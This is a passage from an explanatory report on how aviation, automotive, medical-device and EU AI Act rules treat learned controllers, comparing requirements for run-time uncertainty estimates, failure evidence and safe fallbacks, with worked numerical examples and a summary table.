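Combining a learned controller with a fallback can make a demanding safety target easier to demonstrate. Suppose the controller gets into danger once in 10,000 hours, and the fallback fails to rescue it once in 10,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, the machine crashes once in 100 million hours. Engineers could test each part with about 30,000 trials without a failure, instead of running the whole machine for 300 million hours without a crash. But if the fog that misleads the controller also blinds the fallback in 1 out of 100 of these dangerous situations, the crash rate is about 100 times as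 high, and testing the two parts separately in clear weather would not reveal this.

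## What regulators and standards require

The maker of a learned controller usually needs a regulator's approval before the controller can fly passengers or dose patients. None of the main regulatory texts and standards on aviation, road vehicles or medical devices clearly requires the controller to estimate its uncertainty at run time. Most require evidence of how well the system performs or how often it fails, and several require a safe response when something goes wrong. European aviation guidance comes closest to requiring a run-time estimate, because it expects a monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions.

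Laws bind manufacturers, while guidance describes what a regulator expects to accept. Industry standards are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires them.

### European aviation

Aircraft safety engineers normally assign a probability of random failure to hardware but not to software, where they rely on a strict development process to keep errors out. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) departs from this practice in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. Where a safety assessment needs numbers, the applicant's performance metrics should give a "conservative estimation of the probability of occurrence" of each way the learned component can fail.

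The applicant can start from the network's error on its training data and add an allowance for how much worse it may do on new data. For example, if the network fails in 0.5% of training cases and engineers can show that its failure rate on new data is at most 0.3 percentage points higher, the assessment would use a failure rate of 0.8%. This is assurance uncertainty, and the network doesn't have to compute it.

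EASA also wants applicants to list every source of uncertainty and classify it as epistemic or aleatoric. It addresses epistemic uncertainty at design time, through objectives for data and training. Applicants should reduce aleatoric uncertainty, such as sensor noise, where practical and assess its effect on the whole system. Run-time estimates are optional. EASA notes only that AI applications "may be able to estimate uncertainties associated with their outputs", and that a monitor could use these estimates.

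EASA is firmer about unfamiliar inputs. The applicant has to define an *operational design domain*, the range of conditions the model is meant to handle. EASA then expects a monitor that detects inputs outside the domain, functions that keep the system safe when such inputs occur, or a combination of such measures. For the drone that holds its height, the monitor could check that altitude and vertical speed are within their permitted ranges. Camera images are much harder to check and may need a separate detector for unfamiliar images. Such a detector is close to a run-time uncertainty estimate. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II*, a study of neural networks in aviation, covers these detectors and the validation of uncertainty estimates.

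A range check would not detect the balancing robot's damaged motor, because the tilt and the command can both look normal. The engineers could add the motor's response to the definition of the domain, but the monitor would then have to estimate that response, and the error in the estimate, while the robot runs. If the permitted range is 0.4 to 1.8, an estimate of 0.5 shows that the response is in range if the error is at most 0.05, but not if the error could be 0.3. A rule about the operating domain can therefore lead to run-time uncertainty estimates even if it doesn't mention them.

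For now, EASA will not accept machine learning in items at the two highest assurance levels, which cover the functions whose failure would do the most harm. This restriction protects passengers without relying on an estimate of a network's uncertainty, much as flying slowly protects delivery Controller B.

#### From guidance to rules

In November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. According to the agency, as quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations in service, and operators would need to be able to intervene safely. Safety-related systems could not keep learning in operation, so developers would train updates offline and introduce them through a controlled process. The proposal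 also addresses uncertain outputs and data from outside the intended domain.

These specifications are not yet binding. EASA (2026) still listed NPA 2025-07 as a proposed amendment in a paper for a September conference. A second proposal will connect the specifications to existing aviation rules. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reports that the agency is moving toward separate requirements for different areas of aviation.

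Many of the most successful learned controllers were trained by reinforcement learning, which Issue 02 did not cover. EASA (2026) added it in Proposed Issue 03, along with operations where no human is present, and took comments until 12 August. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the new issue's opening chapters, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system and aims for bounded uncertainty instead. The essay also describes a proposal to let a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where failure would be most catastrophic. Applicants would probably need to compare accident or incident rates to show such a benefit, which would make outside evidence more valuable.

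#### A joint standard still in draft

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft (ARP6983 in the United States, ED-324 in Europe). In August 2025, they planned to publish it in June 2026 (SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) expects regulators to recognise the standard as a way of complying with the coming rules. It describes a two-stage development process in which engineers first design and validate the model, then implement it and verify it on the hardware that will run it. This requires evidence about development, but it remains open whether the final text will also require a run-time estimate or a fallback. EUROCAE plans a separate report, due in June 2027, on what the standard lacks for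 reinforcement learning, so suitable guidance for a policy like RAPTOR may take longer.

### American aviation and controllers that adapt

The US Federal Aviation Administration expects its existing rules to be adequate for learned systems. They require the designer to show that equipment performs its intended function and that the effects of any failure are acceptable. For the worst failures on an airliner, this leads to the one-in-a-billion target. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* doesn't prescribe one kind of evidence. The agency agrees on methods project by project and wants companies to gain experience with lower-risk uses first, such as small drones.

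The FAA considers its existing software guidance inadequate for neural networks. Engineers can normally trace each part of a program back to a requirement, but they can't do this for thousands of learned weights. The FAA's roadmap suggests that extensive stress testing may help compensate for this, but it doesn't require the network to output an uncertainty estimate.

The roadmap distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed in operation, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing. A developer can test a fixed system before use and retest each new version. If the system changes in operation, nobody can approve every version in advance, so the safety case has to cover the learning process. The FAA considers this a research topic that may need new regulations.

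Implicit adaptation is hard to place in either class. RAPTOR's parameters stay fixed in flight, which suggests learned AI, but its memory changes. A regulator who checked only that the parameters were fixed could miss how the controller responds as its memory changes, which is the behaviour that most needs testing. Tests of such a policy need to include whole flights with faults that begin partway through, not just single inputs.

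### Road vehicles

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a camera works as designed but fails to show a pedestrian against low sun. The standard classifies situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers have to find unknown hazards and reduce the known ones until the remaining risk meets a stated criterion. They also set validation targets, such as a distance to drive without hazardous behaviour. If the risk is too high, they can improve the sensors, restrict where the car drives or hand control to a fallback. A run-time uncertainty estimate could help, but the standard does not require one.

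ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI components. It is a publicly available specification, not a full international standard. Developers have to support a safety argument with evidence about data, training and tests. Uncertainty estimates and run-time monitors are among the design measures they can choose.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around a *safety case*, a structured argument that a product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. It doesn't set a required crash rate or test distance. The developer has to choose *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements that can show a claim in the safety case is wrong. For example, if a robotaxi company claims that its cars enter a closed construction zone no more than once in every million times they pass one, three entries in 300,000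 passes would be strong evidence against the claim, even if no car hit anything. The developer also has to argue that the vehicle responds acceptably when faults occur or when it leaves its intended domain.

The ISO and UL documents are voluntary in themselves, but EU Regulation 2022/1426 is binding for the approval of fully automated vehicles. It requires the vehicle to recognise the limits of its domain and bring itself to a state of minimal risk when it can't continue. It also suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but lets manufacturers justify other measures. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate directly would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at an average of 25 miles per hour. Few manufacturers could drive that far before approval, so manufacturers need other evidence too. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo,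 Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives guidance on testing for such approvals.

### Automated insulin dosing

An automated insulin system has a glucose sensor, a controller and a pump. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a category for the controller in 2019, when it authorised Control-IQ, made by Tandem. The rule for this category, 21 CFR 862.1356, requires clinical data that represent the intended patients and realistic use. The manufacturer must specify which sensors and pumps are good enough to connect, and show that treatment stays safe if communication between them fails. The FDA can also require data collection after approval to monitor for rare harms. The rule does not require the controller to estimate its own uncertainty.

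#### What a trial could show

In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) compared 112 people given Control-IQ for six months with 56 others. The Control-IQ group's share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group's stayed at 59%.

Nobody in the trial had severe hypoglycaemia, which is low blood sugar that leaves a person needing help. The Control-IQ group was followed for about 56 person-years, so if events are independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate is still about 5 cases per 100 people per year. The trial therefore measured the average benefit much better than the rate of the rarest harms, which is a good reason to collect data after approval.

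#### What limits the dose

Control-IQ predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. It reduces background insulin if the prediction is below 112.5 mg/dL and stops it below 70. If the prediction is above 180, it can give an extra dose of up to 6 units, at most once an hour. This dose is only 60% of the amount it calculates would bring glucose down to 110.

The 60% makes a large difference when the patient's settings are wrong. Take the earlier invented patient, whose glucose would reach 300 without more insulin and whose response to one unit is somewhere between 30 and 60. Suppose the controller is set to 45. The full calculated dose would be (300 − 110)/45 = 4.2 units, and 60% of that is 2.5 units. Leaving aside how slowly insulin acts, the results would be:

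| True effect of one unit | Glucose after the full dose | Glucose after 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 173 | 224 |
| 45 | 110 | 186 |
| 60 | 47 | 148 |

The full dose would leave the most sensitive patient dangerously low. The smaller dose would leave the least sensitive patient too high, but the controller can measure again and give more later.

A fixed rule gives the controller this protection without a run-time uncertainty estimate. As with the drone's height margin, the 60% counts as explicit uncertainty at design time only if the designers derived it from a bound, here a bound on how wrong a patient's settings may be.

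#### Whether approved controllers learn

Some approved controllers adapt to the patient. Omnipod 5 updates its dosing from the patient's recent total insulin use each time the patient changes the pump. The iLet, which the FDA cleared in 2023, starts with only the patient's body weight and then adjusts its doses automatically. Neither retrains a neural network on its user. Engineers wrote the adaptation rules in advance, as they did for the X-15. These products are therefore evidence that regulators will accept adaptation, but not that they will accept a policy that learns freely.

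The iLet's main trial, *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022), also had difficulty measuring rare harm. There were 17.7 cases of severe hypoglycaemia per 100 person-years with the device and 10.8 with standard care. The trial lasted only 13 weeks, and these rates come from roughly ten cases with the device and three in a standard-care group half the size. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial could not rule out a real increase.

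In *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas*, Kovatchev, Castillo and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to imitate an existing dosing controller and compared the two in 15 people during 20-hour sessions. Glucose stayed in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original. The network closely matched the original under supervision, but the study was far too small to measure the risk of a rare wrong dose.

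A manufacturer that wants to update a learned controller can ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*. In the plan, the manufacturer states which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. The FDA's wider draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, issued in January 2025, recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals, including for relevant groups of patients. These uncertainty estimates are for the reviewer, and the device does not need to use them when it chooses a dose.

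### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which developers may achieve through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". The article does not mention run-time uncertainty estimates.

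EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the EU Council gave final approval in June to changes to the Act. The changes postpone some of its requirements, and ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes them as the first major revision of how the Act takes effect. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

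The article's requirements don't apply directly to aircraft or cars, but the Act obliges the EU to take them into account when writing the rules for those sectors. EASA's 2025 proposal is meant to do this for aviation.

### Why a certifier may want the number anyway

Suppose two companies submit the identical drones from the earlier example, both with a 17-centimetre margin. One company derived the margin from a stated limit on the disturbance, and the other chose it by intuition. A certifier can check the first company's limit by measuring the air near the floor. The second company gives no limit to check, so the certifier has to rely much more on test flights.

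A stated limit also helps when the product changes. If new propellers raise the greatest disturbance to 2.5 m/s², 2.5 m/s² of braking remains, and a drone falling at 2 m/s needs 80 centimetres to stop instead of 57. The first company can calculate that its margin has to grow from 17 to 40 centimetres, while the second has no calculation to update.

After approval, a regulator can compare a stated failure rate with the failures that actually occur. If a manufacturer has claimed at most one failure in 1,000 flights, the regulator should expect no more than about three in 3,000 flights. If the claim were true and failures were independent, the probability of ten or more would be only about 0.1%, so that many failures would give the regulator good grounds to investigate.

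Safety engineers also need a bound on a learned controller's failure rate before they can count the controller toward the safety target of a system with a fallback. Without that bound, a cautious assessor would have to assume that the controller could cause an emergency at any time, so the fallback alone would have to meet the target.

These benefits are reasons for explicit uncertainty, but not for making the controller compute it in operation, because a certifier can get them all from uncertainty stated at design time or measured from outside the controller. Requiring every controller to display a confidence level would achieve little if the levels were badly calibrated or no one knew how to respond to them. A run-time estimate is necessary for certification when the safety case depends on it, for example when the system must detect by itself that it has left its domain and no simpler check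 is adequate.

In the table, "optional" means that developers may use a measure but do not have to.

| Text and status | Uncertainty estimate inside the system | Evidence about failures or performance | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 (guidance) | Optional, but domain monitoring expected | Yes | Safe operation outside the domain |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 (proposal) | Uncertain outputs addressed | Yes | Human intervention |
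| ARP6983/ED-324 (draft) | Open | Development evidence | Open |
| FAA (existing rules and roadmap) | No | Yes, in no fixed form | Where needed to make failures acceptable |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | No | Yes | Optional |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Optional | Yes | Optional |
| UL 4600 (voluntary standard) | Optional | Yes, with no set pass mark | Acceptable response to faults |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (binding) | No | Yes | Yes |
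| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices (January 2025 draft) | No | Yes, with confidence intervals | Depends on the device's risks |
| FDA rule on insulin controllers (binding) | No | Clinical data | Yes, if communication fails |
| AI Act, Article 15 (applies from December 2027 or August 2028) | No | Declared accuracy | Optional |
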